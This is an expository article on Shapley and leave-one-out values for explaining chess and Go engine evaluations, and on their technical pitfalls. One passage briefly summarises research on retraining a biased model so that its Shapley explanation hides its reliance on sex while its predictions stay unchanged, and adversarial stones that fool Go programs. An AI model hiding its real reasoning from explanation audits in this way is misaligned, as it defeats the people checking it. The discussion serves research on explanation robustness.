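Errors with the kings are common. Suppose White's king is on g1 in the position to explain and on c1 in the position that supplies the replacements. The spliced board has two white kings if the program keeps g1 and replaces c1, and none if it does the reverse. When the program keeps a fraction u of the squares, the chance of one of these errors is 2u(1 − u). In a Shapley calculation u runs evenly from 0 to 1, so the average chance is 1/3. If Black's king has also moved, and the kings occupy four different squares in the two positions, the chance that both sides have exactly one king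 is the average of [1 − 2u(1 − u)]², which is 7/15, so more than half of the spliced boards in this case have the wrong number of kings for at least one side.

A program could avoid this by taking replacements only from positions where both kings are on the same squares as in x. It would then be conditioning on the kings, and someone would have to explain why it conditions on them but not on the pawns in front of them.

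Removing pieces also produces illegal and unfamiliar boards, but every remaining piece was on the same square in the original position. A spliced middlegame can contain pieces from two unrelated games, and it is hard to say how its evaluation relates to either.

### Conditioning on a board

The conditional function avoids impossible boards by averaging over positions that can arise, but it is hard to find enough of them. Suppose a collection has 10 million positions and each additional known piece leaves one in five of the remaining matches. After ten pieces, about one match is left (10,000,000/5¹⁰), which is the position to explain. From then on v(S) equals f(x), and any piece that joins later contributes 0. In a position with 20 pieces, each piece joins after the first ten in half of all orders, so in half of the orders its contribution is 0 because the collection is too small, regardless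 of the piece's role in the position.

In the extreme case, any single feature is enough to identify the input. Whichever feature joins first then gets all the credit, and averaging over orders gives every feature the same Shapley value, regardless of how the model uses it. Yeh and colleagues describe this as the main criticism of conditioning on the available data, and attribute it to Sundararajan and Najmi.

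The other problem is that the visible part of a board reveals a lot about the hidden part, and more data would not solve it. If we hide only the white queen's square in a level middlegame, the other 63 squares show a black queen and otherwise equal material. Nearly every matching position from real games would have a white queen on the hidden square, so hiding it hardly changes v, even though taking the queen off the board would probably lose the game for White.

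In Tic-Tac-Toe, any eight squares determine the ninth if we know who started and whose turn it is. Suppose crosses always start and it is their turn, so the board has equal numbers of crosses and noughts. If the eight visible squares have one more nought than crosses, the hidden square has a cross. If they have one more cross than noughts, it has a nought, and if the numbers are equal, it is empty. Hiding any single square therefore removes no information, so under the conditional function every square has a leave-one-out value of zero, even if one of them decides the game.

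The Shapley values don't have to be zero, because hiding two or more squares leaves uncertainty. But each square contributes nothing in the one-ninth of orders in which it joins last, so its value comes entirely from coalitions in which other squares are missing too. The same argument applies to Go if the program has counts of the stones each side has played and lost to capture. In chess, captures make the count less certain, so the rest of the board usually makes the contents of a hidden square likely but not certain.

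### Hiding a piece from the program that moves

Removal, replacement and conditioning all produce an evaluation, but none measures how well a program would play if it couldn't see the piece. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek have studied this question for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. In a board game, the actions are moves and the reward is the result of the game. The program's policy, π, gives the probability that it plays each move in each position.

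In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), Beechey, Smith and Şimşek argued that earlier researchers had often been unclear about what they were explaining. Some had applied Shapley values to a program's policy and others to its value function, which predicts future reward. Neither approach shows how much a feature contributes to the program's success. The 2025 framework therefore uses separate characteristic functions for behaviour, outcomes (which the 2023 paper calls performance) and predictions.

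For behaviour, v(S) is the probability of a certain move a when the program knows only the features in S. It is an average over the positions that fit those features, weighted by how often the program meets them:

$$\pi_S(a) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\pi(X, a) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

Of all the policies that use only the features in S, this one is closest to the original policy, measured by the mean squared difference in the probability of each move.

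For performance, the program uses π_S to choose its move in the position x and goes back to its normal policy π in every other position. The characteristic function is the total reward G that it can then expect:

$$v_{\text{perf}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[G \mid \text{start at } x,\ \text{use } \pi_S \text{ at } x \text{ and } \pi \text{ elsewhere}\bigr]$$

For predictions, v(S) is the conditional value function applied to the program's own estimate V of the reward:

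$$v_{\text{pred}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[V(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

Credit for behaviour can differ from credit for performance, as in the road sign example. At the first junction, the arrow and the distance each get 0.25 for the decision to turn right. For performance they both get zero, because the left road also leads to the destination and is just as long. Similarly, a chess piece could determine which of two equally good moves an engine plays without affecting the result.

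#### The Tic-Tac-Toe example

The clearest case is a Tic-Tac-Toe position that appears in both papers. The program plays crosses, and its opponent plays noughts without making mistakes. The opponent moved first and has two noughts in line with the bottom-centre square, so the program must play there or lose. The reward is −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, and the program can't win against such an opponent.

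For predictions, all nine squares get zero. Every position the program reaches leads to a draw, so its value function always gives 0 and no square can change the estimate. For performance, the two squares with noughts get the highest values. When the program can't see them, it may lose because it fails to block.

Taking the noughts off the board would give yet another answer. Suppose they are in the centre and top centre, and the program's cross is in the top-left corner. If the centre nought disappears, the program can take the centre and force a win. The centre nought's contribution is therefore negative if absent means removed from the board, positive if it means hidden from the program, and zero if it means unknown when predicting the result, which is a draw in any case.

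The ninth-square argument doesn't fully apply to this experiment, because Beechey and colleagues let either side start. On the program's turn, the board may have equal numbers of crosses and noughts or one extra nought. If the program's only cross is hidden, the other squares show two noughts and no crosses, so the hidden square must have a cross. If one of the noughts is hidden, that square could have a nought or be empty, so the program can't determine whether it needs to block. If the program's input also included which side started, hiding a single square would never affect its play, and the noughts would get their credit only from coalitions with at least two hidden squares.

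#### When information hurts, and when bad news helps

A feature can also make a program play worse. In one of the small grid worlds that Beechey and colleagues use, a program has to find the shortest path to a goal. The right move from one square is north. Without its coordinates, the program goes north with probability 6/7, because that is the right move from most squares. If it is given only its row, it could be on either of two squares, and the right move from one of them is east. The probability of going north falls to 2/3, and the expected reward falls from 6.83 to 6.5. If it is given only its column, it always goes north, and the expected reward is 7. The Shapley values for performance are +0.33 for the column and −0.17 for the row.

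Chess has many situations like this. A program that saw White's queen and bishop lined up against h7 but not the knight on f6 might play worse than one that saw none of the three. The queen and bishop would then have negative values for performance in some coalitions, although they are White's strongest attacking pieces.

The opposite also happens, as the 2025 paper shows with a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind. The program has to guess a two-letter code of As and Bs. It guesses AA and learns that one letter is right, so the code is AB or BA. This clue has a positive value for performance because it helps the program choose its next guess, but a negative value for prediction because learning that no letters were right would have been better, since only BB would remain. Similarly, noticing an opponent's threat in chess lowers the evaluation but improves the next move.

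#### Limits of the approach

The definition of performance covers a single decision. The program chooses its move in position x without information about the hidden piece, then has full information for every later move. A piece that matters only several moves later may get little credit, because the program can take it into account by then. The 2023 paper also has a version in which the feature stays hidden in every position. That version measures how useful a source of information is over a whole game, so it is less informative about the position on the board.

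A program with a partial view might also choose an impossible move, such as sliding a bishop through a square that holds a hidden knight. The 2025 framework sets the probability of such moves to zero and scales up the others. This is reasonable, but it reveals some of the hidden information, since the list of legal moves shows that something is blocking the bishop.

Averaging Shapley values over many games does not show which squares usually matter, at least for behaviour and prediction. Beechey and colleagues prove that each feature's values average exactly zero over the positions the program meets, because they measure departures from an average and those departures cancel out. Performance values need not average zero. In the grid world described above, the version that hides a feature in every position gives averages of 1.43 for the column and 0.64 for the row.

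The authors warn against reading too much into any of these numbers, and their own work shows why. In the 2023 paper, they accidentally swapped the values for two features in a task where a taxi has to collect a passenger, then gave a plausible reason why the taxi's vertical position should matter more than its horizontal position. When they corrected the mistake in 2025, they noted that this reasoning had considered only some of the coalitions. If experts can explain the wrong numbers convincingly, then a chess player's ability to explain a set of piece values is weak evidence that the values are right.

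### What the calculation costs

Removal needs one evaluation per coalition. The definitions based on conditioning need, for each coalition, an average over all the positions the program might meet. Measuring performance takes the most computation, because each combination of a position and a coalition gives a slightly different policy, and finding each policy's expected reward is a separate learning problem. Beechey and colleagues say that four-by-four Minesweeper, with about 175,000 positions, is at the limit of what they can compute exactly.

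Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, train neural networks to estimate the values instead. One network learns to predict the policy's move probabilities from inputs in which some features are masked. Positions that differ only in the masked features give it the same input, so its best prediction is the average of the policy's move probabilities over those positions, which is π_S. Another network learns to output the Shapley values directly and, once trained, can explain any position in a single step.

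They checked the method on a version of Mastermind with 8 features and 53 positions, for which they could also calculate the exact answers. The mean squared error fell below 0.01 for each network, so the typical error was less than 0.1. If the error were the same on Spinnato's probability scale, it would not change the sign of a rook's value of 0.28, but it could easily reverse the order of two pieces with similar values. Networks trained on another network's estimates were also less accurate than those trained on exact values, because errors accumulate.

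The method then scaled to much larger versions of the game, with 24, 30 and 36 features. The largest has at least 280 billion positions, and an exact calculation would combine them with 2³⁶ coalitions, giving about 2 × 10²² terms for a single explanation. The masked network needed between 1.1 and 1.3 million training updates and the Shapley network between 0.7 and 0.8 million, with no clear increase as the game grew. Beechey and Şimşek did not record the computing time or hardware. They also point out that nobody can check the accuracy at this size. A low training error for the Shapley network shows only that it agrees with the masked network, which may itself be wrong.

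They found a faster method that doesn't need the masked network. Each time training the Shapley network requires a value of v(S), the program picks one random position that matches the features in S and uses the policy's move probability there. Single samples are noisy, but the noise averages out during training. In the small version of Mastermind, this method halved the total training time and was as accurate as training on exact values.

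The method that takes less computation still needs positions that fit each coalition, and so does the masked network, though less directly. Yeh and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible network trained on masked data will reproduce plain averages over the matching training examples. Where only one example matches, the network learns that example's value. A chess engine can generate any number of new games by playing itself, but few of them would share more than a handful of pieces with a particular middlegame position.

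## Can the evaluation of a board with pieces missing be trusted?

A Shapley value for a chess piece depends mostly on positions that nobody has ever played, made by removing pieces from the original board. These positions can cause three problems. A position may be illegal, so an engine can't evaluate it until someone alters it. It may be legal but so unlike the positions a network trained on that the network's evaluation is unreliable. Even when the evaluation is right, the position may have too little in common with the original to help explain it. A stronger engine would help only with the second problem.

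### Illegal positions and their repair

In chess, a player may not end a turn with their own king in check, so Black's king can't be in check when it is White's turn. Removing a piece that shields Black's king from a white rook, bishop or queen breaks this rule. Removing a piece that shields White's king doesn't, because White may be in check on its own turn.

Spinnato's program repairs an illegal position by giving the move to the other side and, if that fails, scores it 0.5. A small example shows how this affects the values. White has a king on h2 and a rook on e1. Black has a king on e8, a pawn on e7 and a rook on a1. White is to move and wins by taking Black's rook, since a rook beats a single pawn so far from promotion.

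Suppose the black pawn joins last. Before it joins, the white rook is giving check on White's turn, which is illegal, so the program gives the move to Black. Black's rook then takes the white rook, and Black wins. The evaluation is 0 without the pawn and 1 with it, so the black pawn's marginal contribution is +1 in White's favour. The pawn gets this credit only because it blocks the check, which gives White the move back.

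If Black's king were on d8 instead, every reduced position would be legal. The table compares the two cases assuming perfect play, with 1 for a White win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a White loss.

| Pieces present besides the kings | Black king on e8 | Black king on d8 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| white rook | 1 (move passed to Black) | 1 |
| black rook | 0 | 0 |
| black pawn | 0 | 0 |
| white rook, black rook | 0 (move passed to Black) | 1 |
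| white rook, black pawn | 1 | 1 |
| black rook, black pawn | 0 | 0 |
| all three | 1 | 1 |

With the king on d8, the pawn contributes −0.5 in the two orders in which it joins first and 0 in the other four, so its Shapley value is −1/6. With the king on e8, it also contributes +1 in the two orders in which it joins last, so the repair changes its value to +1/6.

If White's king were on a5, removing the pawn would leave both kings in check. The position would be illegal whichever side was to move, so the program would score it 0.5, an arbitrary draw. The pawn's contribution when added last, measured against that score, would be +0.5.

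Passing the move has some justification, because the repaired position is the one that would arise if White could use its turn to make the piece vanish. For the white pawn on f4 in Spinnato's example, this is close to a discovered check, a normal chess move in which one piece moves out of the way so that another gives check. But White then uses a turn in some coalitions and not in others, so the pawn's value of −0.16 combines the effect of the pawn with the effect of the turn.

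The repair also affects his example with two pinned queens. Removing Black's queen exposes Black's king to the bishop on White's turn, so the program gives Black the move. Removing White's queen exposes White's king, which is legal on White's turn, so White keeps the move. The program treats the two pins differently, so the queens' values are not strictly comparable.

Such cases are fairly common. Suppose k pieces shield Black's king from a white attacker. At a random stage of a random order, the attacker is present and all k shields are absent with probability 1/((k+1)(k+2)). This is 1/6 with one shield and 1/12 with two, and a crowded board may have several such lines of attack.

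Castling could cause another problem, because Spinnato keeps the original castling rights in every reduced position, even when the rook has been removed. He doesn't explain how the program handles this. If it treats the position as illegal, passing the move won't help, and every coalition without that rook will score 0.5.

Tang and colleagues remove only one piece at a time and skip illegal positions instead of repairing them. In one example, a black pawn on g6 stands between a white piece on e4 and Black's king on h7. They can't value the pawn because removing it would leave Black's king in check on White's move, which is illegal. They report that about 1% of piece values could not be computed, either for this reason or because Stockfish can behave differently from run to run when it uses several processor threads, but they don't say how much each cause contributed.

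The missing one per cent of values are not a random sample. A black piece that shields its own king from a white rook, bishop or queen is pinned, so this method can never value Black's pinned pieces on White's turn. Pins are among the things a player would most want explained. The one per cent figure is also of little use for judging Shapley values, because removing many pieces at once opens lines that would stay blocked if only one were removed. The Shapley formula needs a value for every coalition, so it can't skip the positions that this method skips.

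### What happened when KataGo's board lost stones

Go has no king and no check, so removing stones rarely makes a position illegal, but a value network may still misjudge the result. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game*, tested this on KataGo, a free program that has beaten top human players. They generated positions by having KataGo play itself, then chose five white and five black stones in each. They evaluated the board with every subset of those ten stones, leaving all the others in place, and used the log-odds that White wins as v.

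Zhou and colleagues then grouped the reduced positions by imbalance (white stones kept minus black stones kept) and averaged v within each group. The curve of averages flattened when one colour greatly outnumbered the other. It would have been roughly straight if every extra stone were worth about the same. They attribute the flattening to the training data, because the two sides have similar numbers of stones in real games.

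This flattening can create interactions that have nothing to do with how the stones work together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first two extra white stones add 2 points each and any more add nothing, regardless of where they are. The score is then 0, 2, 4, 4, 4, 4 for zero to five extra stones. The alternating sum for interactions gives 4 − (3 × 4) + (3 × 2) = −2 for three stones, +4 for four and −6 for five. Someone looking for patterns would find strong five-stone shapes, even though the score depends only on the number of stones.

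Zhou and colleagues try to prove the effect by approximating the curve with a quadratic and arguing that the squared terms cannot cancel. But they do cancel for any set of three or more stones. With scores of 0, 1, 4 and 9, for example, the three-stone interaction is 9 − 12 + 3 = 0. A gentle bend in the curve creates only pairwise interactions. Interactions among many stones require a sharper bend, such as the plateau in the example above. Their measurements may well show such a plateau, but the proof doesn't establish that it causes the interactions they found.

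Their correction subtracts a separate offset for each imbalance k:

$$u(S) = v(S) - a_k$$

Each a_k starts as the average score for that imbalance. An optimisation program then adjusts these offsets, along with other parameters, to minimise the total size of the interactions. Interactions among many stones became much weaker, partly because the program chose the offsets to shrink interactions, so the drop doesn't show that the remaining ones are closer to what KataGo has learned about Go. The offsets also remove some real information, because extra stones are usually an advantage.

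The correction subtracts an offset that depends only on how many stones of each colour are present. By additivity and symmetry, this changes the Shapley values of all five white stones by the same amount, and those of all five black stones by the opposite amount. The ranking of stones within each colour therefore stays the same. If KataGo misjudges a particular stone on an unfamiliar board, the correction cannot fix that error.

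The flattening may also come from the win-rate scale, because win rates change little when one side is far ahead, even on familiar boards. *Derived metrics for the game of Go* (2020) describes games in which Black starts with a large handicap and steadily loses ground, while Black's estimated chance of winning stays above 90%. Log-odds stretch the scale near 100%, but a network gains little in training from distinguishing a 99.9% chance from a 99.99% one. KataGo can also estimate the final margin in points. If that estimate kept rising in a straight line as stones were removed, the win-rate scale would be the likelier cause of the flattening. If it flattened too, the likelier cause would be that the boards are unfamiliar. No later study appears to have run this check or repeated the original measurement.

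### What search can correct

A value network used without search has to extrapolate from its training to evaluate a board with pieces missing. A program that searches can first play out the captures and checks. Stockfish also relies on a network at the end of each line it searches, but by then an extreme material imbalance has often led to mate or a simple ending.

An endgame tablebase stores the exact result of every legal position with only a few pieces, usually up to seven including the kings, so it doesn't matter how unfamiliar the position is. It can't replace the engine on a full board because most of the coalitions are too large. Adding n non-king pieces in a random order produces one coalition of each size from 0 to n, and a seven-piece tablebase covers sizes 0 to 5. That is 6 of the 11 coalitions when there are 10 non-king pieces, but only 6 of 31 when there are 30.

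In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) measured how well a chess network without search handles unusual positions. They trained it to predict Stockfish's best move in more than 500 million positions from online games. They left out every position that can arise only through pawn promotion, such as one with three white queens or with two white bishops on squares of the same colour. They then tested the network on these positions.

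| Test positions | Legal moves | Same first choice as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary positions | 100% | 56% |
| More pieces of one type than a side starts with | 97% | 30% |
| Two bishops on the same colour | 98% | 31% |
| White has 3 to 15 knights and 2 to 4 rooks | 90% | 2% |

The network could still move the pieces legally, but was much worse at choosing among the moves. Part of the drop may be because many moves win on a board with 15 extra knights, so a move that differs from Stockfish's top choice is not necessarily a mistake. On puzzles with one good move, agreement fell only from 70.5% to 67.7% when the boards were unfamiliar. The study also tested moves rather than evaluations, and its unfamiliar boards had extra pieces rather than missing ones.

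Whole games gave clearer evidence that search helps. Mészáros and colleagues entered the network in tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish. It came third of six in normal chess, but fifth in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting places of the pieces behind the pawns. They attribute the drop to Stockfish's search for good moves, which works the same way in both games.

*Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, 2023) reports that AlphaZero is about 1,000 rating points weaker when it picks moves from its network alone, without search. With that gap, the weaker side would expect to score less than 1%. Search still has limits, though, and the paper points out that some unusual positions confuse even the best engines, although human players can solve most of them.

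Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, found something similar in Go with only one or two extra stones. They looked for stones that did not affect the outcome, according to a program running a longer search, but that led the attacked program into a bad move. With two such stones, their attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against networks alone and more than 58% against programs that searched with 50 simulations. Amateur players agreed that 90% of the examples they checked were obvious mistakes.

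Lan and colleagues were searching for failures, so these rates don't apply to stones removed at random. Still, a stone that makes no difference to the game should have a Shapley value near zero, and their results suggest that a network's evaluations can't be relied on to produce one. Spinnato uses Stockfish, which is safer in this respect than a network without search, but its brief searches of reduced positions leave little time to correct a wrong initial evaluation.

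### Changing the explanation without changing the play

Frye and colleagues showed that retraining an income model can hide its dependence on sex from the replacement value function. Yeh and colleagues, building on an attack published by Slack and colleagues in 2020, ran a similar test on several value functions. They biased their own income model by making the income in the data depend partly on sex. They then trained it further so that sex had the opposite effect on unrealistic inputs, while its predictions stayed the same for over 99% of the test data.

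Under the replacement value function, the Shapley value of sex went from positive to negative. Under the conditional function it fell by more than half. Under their own Joint Baseline function it hardly changed, because that function multiplies the model's output by the probability of the input:

$$v(S) = f(x_S, x'_{\bar S})\; p(x_S, x'_{\bar S})$$

Here x′ is the baseline, which in chess would be the board with only the two kings. Changing f has little effect on v wherever p is close to zero.

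On a chessboard, this protection would make the explanation hard to manipulate but uninformative about the pieces. Nearly every reduced middlegame position has a probability close to zero, so v would be close to zero too, however the engine evaluated the position. In the extreme case, only the full board and the board with two kings would have appreciable values, and every piece would get the same share of the difference.

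Unlike a company hiding a biased model, Stockfish's developers gain nothing by making a knight's Shapley value look better, and anyone can run the same public version, so deliberate manipulation is not a worry here. But the experiment also shows that good performance on realistic inputs does little to constrain an explanation that depends on unrealistic ones. Engine developers judge a new network by the games it wins, so two versions could play equally well and still give different evaluations of boards that never occur. Comparing piece values across several versions would be a simple way to check for this. If a piece's value changed a lot while the evaluation of the original position stayed the same, the value would depend more on the engine version than on the piece.

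### Correct evaluations of the wrong board

Even if every reduced position were legal and a perfect engine evaluated them all, many of these positions would have little to do with the original. With 30 non-king pieces, each piece is equally likely to join after any number of the others from 0 to 29, so boards with at most three of the others missing get only 4/30 of the weight, or 13%.

A board with pieces missing can be very different from the actual position. If each side has a queen and the pieces are added in a random order, there is a 1/3 chance that exactly one queen is on the board at a random stage. A side with a queen against none is usually winning easily, so a well-placed white knight may hardly change the probability of winning. In the actual game, with both queens on the board, that knight might be White's main advantage.

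In the Melkumyan–Gabuzyan ending, White's three pawns hem in the bishop. The bishop is added after all three in only a quarter of the orders. In the rest, at least one pawn is missing when the bishop is added, so it may have much more freedom than it had in the game. Even if Stockfish evaluates those boards correctly, the average would still credit the bishop with mobility it lacked in the game.

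Shapley values average over boards with different pieces missing to account for a piece that matters only when another is present. But the formula gives as much weight to adding a knight to two bare kings as to adding it to a position missing only that knight. Other weights could favour boards with only a few pieces missing, but by Shapley's theorem they would not satisfy all four axioms, and the values would generally no longer add up to the evaluation they are meant to explain.

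## What does one number per piece hide when pieces depend on each other?

A leave-one-out value avoids most of the strange boards used to compute a Shapley value, because it removes only one piece. Most players would also find it easier to understand. However, it can give zero to every piece in a group that matters, or give several pieces full credit for the same thing. The Shapley value corrects both faults, but it can give the same numbers to situations that a player would want to tell apart.

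### Removing one piece at a time

In the position where White's queen and bishop threaten mate on h7, v is 0 because Black's knight on f6 prevents it. Removing the queen or the bishop leaves v at 0, and removing the knight raises it to 1.

| Piece | Leave-one-out value | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| White queen | 0 | 1/6 |
| White bishop | 0 | 1/6 |
| Black knight | −1 | −1/3 |
| Sum | −1 | 0 |

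The leave-one-out values are easier to act on. The knight's value of −1 means that mate follows if White can get rid of the knight. The Shapley values give the queen and bishop credit for a mate that White can't play. But the leave-one-out values don't distinguish the queen and bishop from a white pawn doing nothing on the far side of the board, which would also have a value of 0.

Suppose a second black knight stands on g5, where it also guards h7, and the queen and bishop are fixed, so the knights are the only players. White can mate only if both knights are gone, so v is 1 for the empty coalition and 0 for the other three. Removing one knight leaves v at 0 because the other still guards h7, so each has a leave-one-out value of 0. When the knights are added one at a time, the first lowers v from 1 to 0 and the second doesn't change it. Each knight comes first in half of the orders, so each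 has a Shapley value of −1/2.

If Black took the two zeros to mean that the knights could both leave, White would mate. The Shapley values could mislead White instead. Giving up a rook to eliminate one knight achieves nothing while the other remains, but the value of −1/2 might suggest that it gets White halfway to mate.

If the queen and bishop are also treated as players, all four leave-one-out values are 0, even though these are the four pieces contesting h7. The Shapley values are 1/12 each for the queen and bishop and −1/12 for each knight.

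The interactions defined earlier explain the difference. A leave-one-out value is the sum of all the interactions that include the piece:

$$v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\}) = \sum_{S \ni i} I(S)$$

The Shapley value adds the same terms, but first divides each by the number of pieces in S. When the two knights are the players, each knight has an interaction of −1 on its own, and the pair has an interaction of +1 because the second guard is redundant. Each knight's leave-one-out value is −1 + 1 = 0, and its Shapley value is −1 + 1/2 = −1/2.

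The two values suit different purposes. The leave-one-out value measures how the evaluation would change if only this piece left the board now, which is close to what a player needs to know before an exchange. The Shapley value is the piece's share of the difference in evaluation between the full board and the board without any of the pieces being credited. It is useful for dividing the whole evaluation among the pieces, because the shares add up to that difference.

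### Counting the same advantage twice

The browser extension LiChess Tools lets players calculate leave-one-out values on Lichess with the command /piecevalue, which its developer introduced in the blog post *The REAL value of chess pieces*. Stockfish 16.1 evaluates the position to a depth of 20 half-moves, then again with each non-king piece removed in turn. The extension enlarges or shrinks a piece on screen if its value is far from the usual one.

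Some of the results make sense. In one position, the command gave a negative value to a black pawn beside a white bishop. According to the developer, White is ahead by 10 pawns with that pawn on the board, but the game is a draw without it. A black rook in the same position was worth nothing because White was going to capture it whatever Black did. The bishop's value was nonsense because removing it made the position illegal.

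The values are much harder to compare between the two sides. In a puzzle that White wins by force, Black's pieces had very high values because, the developer explains, Black needs every one of them to survive. If Black has five such defenders, each gets full credit for saving the game, so the same game is counted five times. The Shapley value would give each defender a fifth of the credit.

Meerkatze, a reader commenting on *The REAL value of chess pieces*, noticed that the sums of the values don't show who is better. The example begins 1 e4 e5 2 Bc4 Bc5 3 Qf3 Qg5 4 Qxf7+. The bishop on c4 protects White's queen, which is next to Black's king. Meerkatze estimated that the queen and the bishop would each be valued at about 20 pawns, and added that it would be absurd to think both contained those 20 units.

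The figure of 20 is the reader's estimate, not the tool's output, but a simple count of material shows the same effect. Let v be the total value of the queen and bishop White still has after Black's reply, counting the queen as 9 and the bishop as 3. With both on the board, v is 12. With only the queen, Black's king takes it and v is 0. With only the bishop, v is 3, and with neither it is 0.

| Piece | Leave-one-out value | Shapley value |
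|---|---|---|
| Queen | 9 | 4.5 |
| Bishop | 12 | 7.5 |
| Sum | 21 | 12 |

The leave-one-out values add up to 21 when there are only 12 points to share, because the queen's 9 points count once for the queen and again for the bishop that protects it. The Shapley values add up to 12, but they rank the bishop well above the queen, which few players would accept. The queen gets only 4.5 because in half of the orders it joins before the bishop, and Black takes the queen for nothing.

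### Dependence that comes from the scale

Pieces can also seem to depend on each other because of the units used to score the position. Suppose White has two rooks, and each adds 500 centipawns whether or not the other is there, so the rooks don't interact when the score is in centipawns. They do interact when Spinnato's logistic curve converts the scores to probabilities. If the position is level without the rooks, the first one raises White's probability of winning from 0.500 to 0.863, a gain of 0.363. The second raises it to 0.975, a gain of 0.112. Each rook's Shapley value is the average of the two gains, about 0.238.

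The pattern changes if White starts from behind:

| Score without the rooks | First rook adds | Second rook adds | Interaction | Shapley value of each | Leave-one-out value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.363 | 0.112 | −0.25 | 0.238 | 0.112 |
| −500 | 0.363 | 0.363 | 0 | 0.363 | 0.363 |
| −1000 | 0.112 | 0.363 | +0.25 | 0.238 | 0.363 |

The same two rooks seem to get in each other's way in the first row, work independently in the second and help each other in the third, even though their cooperation hasn't changed. The curve is steep near a level score and flat when one side is far ahead, so the results depend on how much other material is on the board.

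The curve correctly reflects that a second extra rook adds little to White's chance of winning when the first is already enough. But someone who saw an interaction of −0.25 might look for an explanation on the board, such as two rooks competing for the same open file, when there is none.

Using centipawns doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. Tang and colleagues took the median leave-one-out value of each type of piece in their collection of grandmaster positions and divided it by the median for a pawn. They compared the results with several established scales, including one that DeepMind researchers derived in 2020 from AlphaZero's predictions:

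| Source | Pawn | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1 | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.5 |
| Leave-one-out, Stockfish 17 | 1 | 3.29 | 3.54 | 3.77 | 5.14 |

Knights and bishops have about their normal values, but a rook is worth hardly more than a bishop, and a queen is worth only about half its usual value. Tang and colleagues suggest this is because Stockfish now calibrates its scores to the chances of a win, draw or loss. A side that has lost a knight is often losing already, so losing a queen instead can't make the result much worse.

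They did not test this explanation. If calibration only multiplies every score by the same number, it leaves the ratios unchanged, so it can't be the whole explanation. The flattening would then have to be in the engine's scores before calibration. One check would be to compare positions that start level with positions where the side with the rook is already a rook behind. If the scale is the cause, removing the rook should lower that side's score less in the second group.

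### How much the rest of the board matters

The same study provides the most evidence on how much a piece's leave-one-out value depends on the other pieces, because it compares predictors that receive the whole board with predictors that don't.

Tang and colleagues built two datasets. The larger has 12,263,049 piece values from 533,540 positions in 7,656 slow games that grandmasters played in 2023. The other has 11,673,269 values from games by the former world champion Magnus Carlsen, including fast online games. Stockfish 17 supplied the correct answers by searching each position to a depth of 20.

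The simplest predictors receive only the type, colour and square of a piece. A fuller one also receives 512 numbers that summarise the whole board. These come from an autoencoder, a network trained to compress a board and then reconstruct it from the compressed version. The table gives the average error on games that the predictors had not seen in training, using the best of the simple predictors for comparison:

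| Dataset | Piece and square only | With the whole board | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmaster games, 2023 | 77.99 centipawns | 65.45 centipawns | 16% |
| Carlsen's games | 83.19 centipawns | 72.67 centipawns | 13% |

The fuller predictor's larger network can't alone explain the improvement. There are ten combinations of colour and non-king piece type, and 64 squares, so a simple predictor has at most 640 different inputs. However large it is, it can't do better than a table with 640 entries. Tang and colleagues tried three simple versions, whose errors differed by less than 1 centipawn.

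Two positions with a black bishop on g7 show what a table of this kind misses. In one, White's pawns on d4, e5 and f4 block the bishop's diagonal, and in the other the bishop helps attack c3. The fuller predictor values the blocked bishop at −453 centipawns and the active one at −950, while the simple predictors give about −539 for both.

The rest of the board may matter more than the reduction in error suggests. The summary leaves out whose turn it is, which can affect any evaluation. The fuller predictor also did better on its training games (an error of 52.87 centipawns on the larger dataset) than on new ones, so it had partly memorised them. However, 6% to 8% of the test positions also appeared in the training data, mostly from common openings, which may have made the predictor look slightly better than it is.

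The results show that the effect of removing a piece depends on the other pieces, but not that the pieces are cooperating. A network that tracked only which side was ahead could also predict more accurately, because of the scale effect in the example with the two rooks. Giving a simple predictor only the material count would show how much of the gain comes from the scale effect.

The study did not calculate Shapley values, so its results don't show how accurate or useful they are. Even a good prediction of a piece's leave-one-out value doesn't show which other pieces are responsible for that value. In an opening position that Tang and colleagues analyse, White's pawns on a2 and h2 have lower predicted values than White's other pawns because, they explain, removing either one would open a file for the rook behind it. The pawn's low value therefore partly reflects what the rook would gain,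 but a reader couldn't tell this from the number alone.

### Can an irrelevant piece have a Shapley value?

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) argue more generally, in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, that Shapley values mislead even when calculated exactly for a model simple enough to check completely.

Their argument depends on a definition of relevance from logic. A set of features explains a prediction if fixing those features guarantees the prediction whatever values the others take, and no smaller part of the set would guarantee it. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one such explanation, and irrelevant otherwise.

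One of Huang and Marques-Silva's examples has three features that can each be 0 or 1. The model outputs x₂ if x₁ is 1 and x₃ if x₁ is 0, so for the input (1, 0, 1) it outputs 0. Fixing x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 guarantees this output, and no other minimal set of features does, so x₃ is irrelevant. Yet x₃ has a Shapley value of 1/8, because they define v(S) as the model's average output over all values of the features not in S. When x₁ is not in S, half of the inputs in the average have x₁ = 0, and for those the model outputs x₃.

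The opposite happens for the input (1, 1, 1), where the output is 1. Here x₁ is relevant because x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1 together guarantee that output, but its Shapley value is 0 because its effects cancel. It raises the average output from 3/4 to 1 when it joins after x₂ alone, and lowers the average from 3/4 to 1/2 when it joins after x₃ alone. In the other orders it changes nothing.

To find out how common such cases are, Huang and Marques-Silva checked all 65,536 functions with four yes-or-no features and a yes-or-no output. For 99.67% of them, at least one input gave an irrelevant feature a nonzero Shapley value. For 62%, at least one input ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one. These percentages make the problem look more common than it is, because a function counts if even one of its 16 inputs is bad. Every irrelevant feature outranked every relevant one in only about 1,500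 of the more than a million pairs of function and input.

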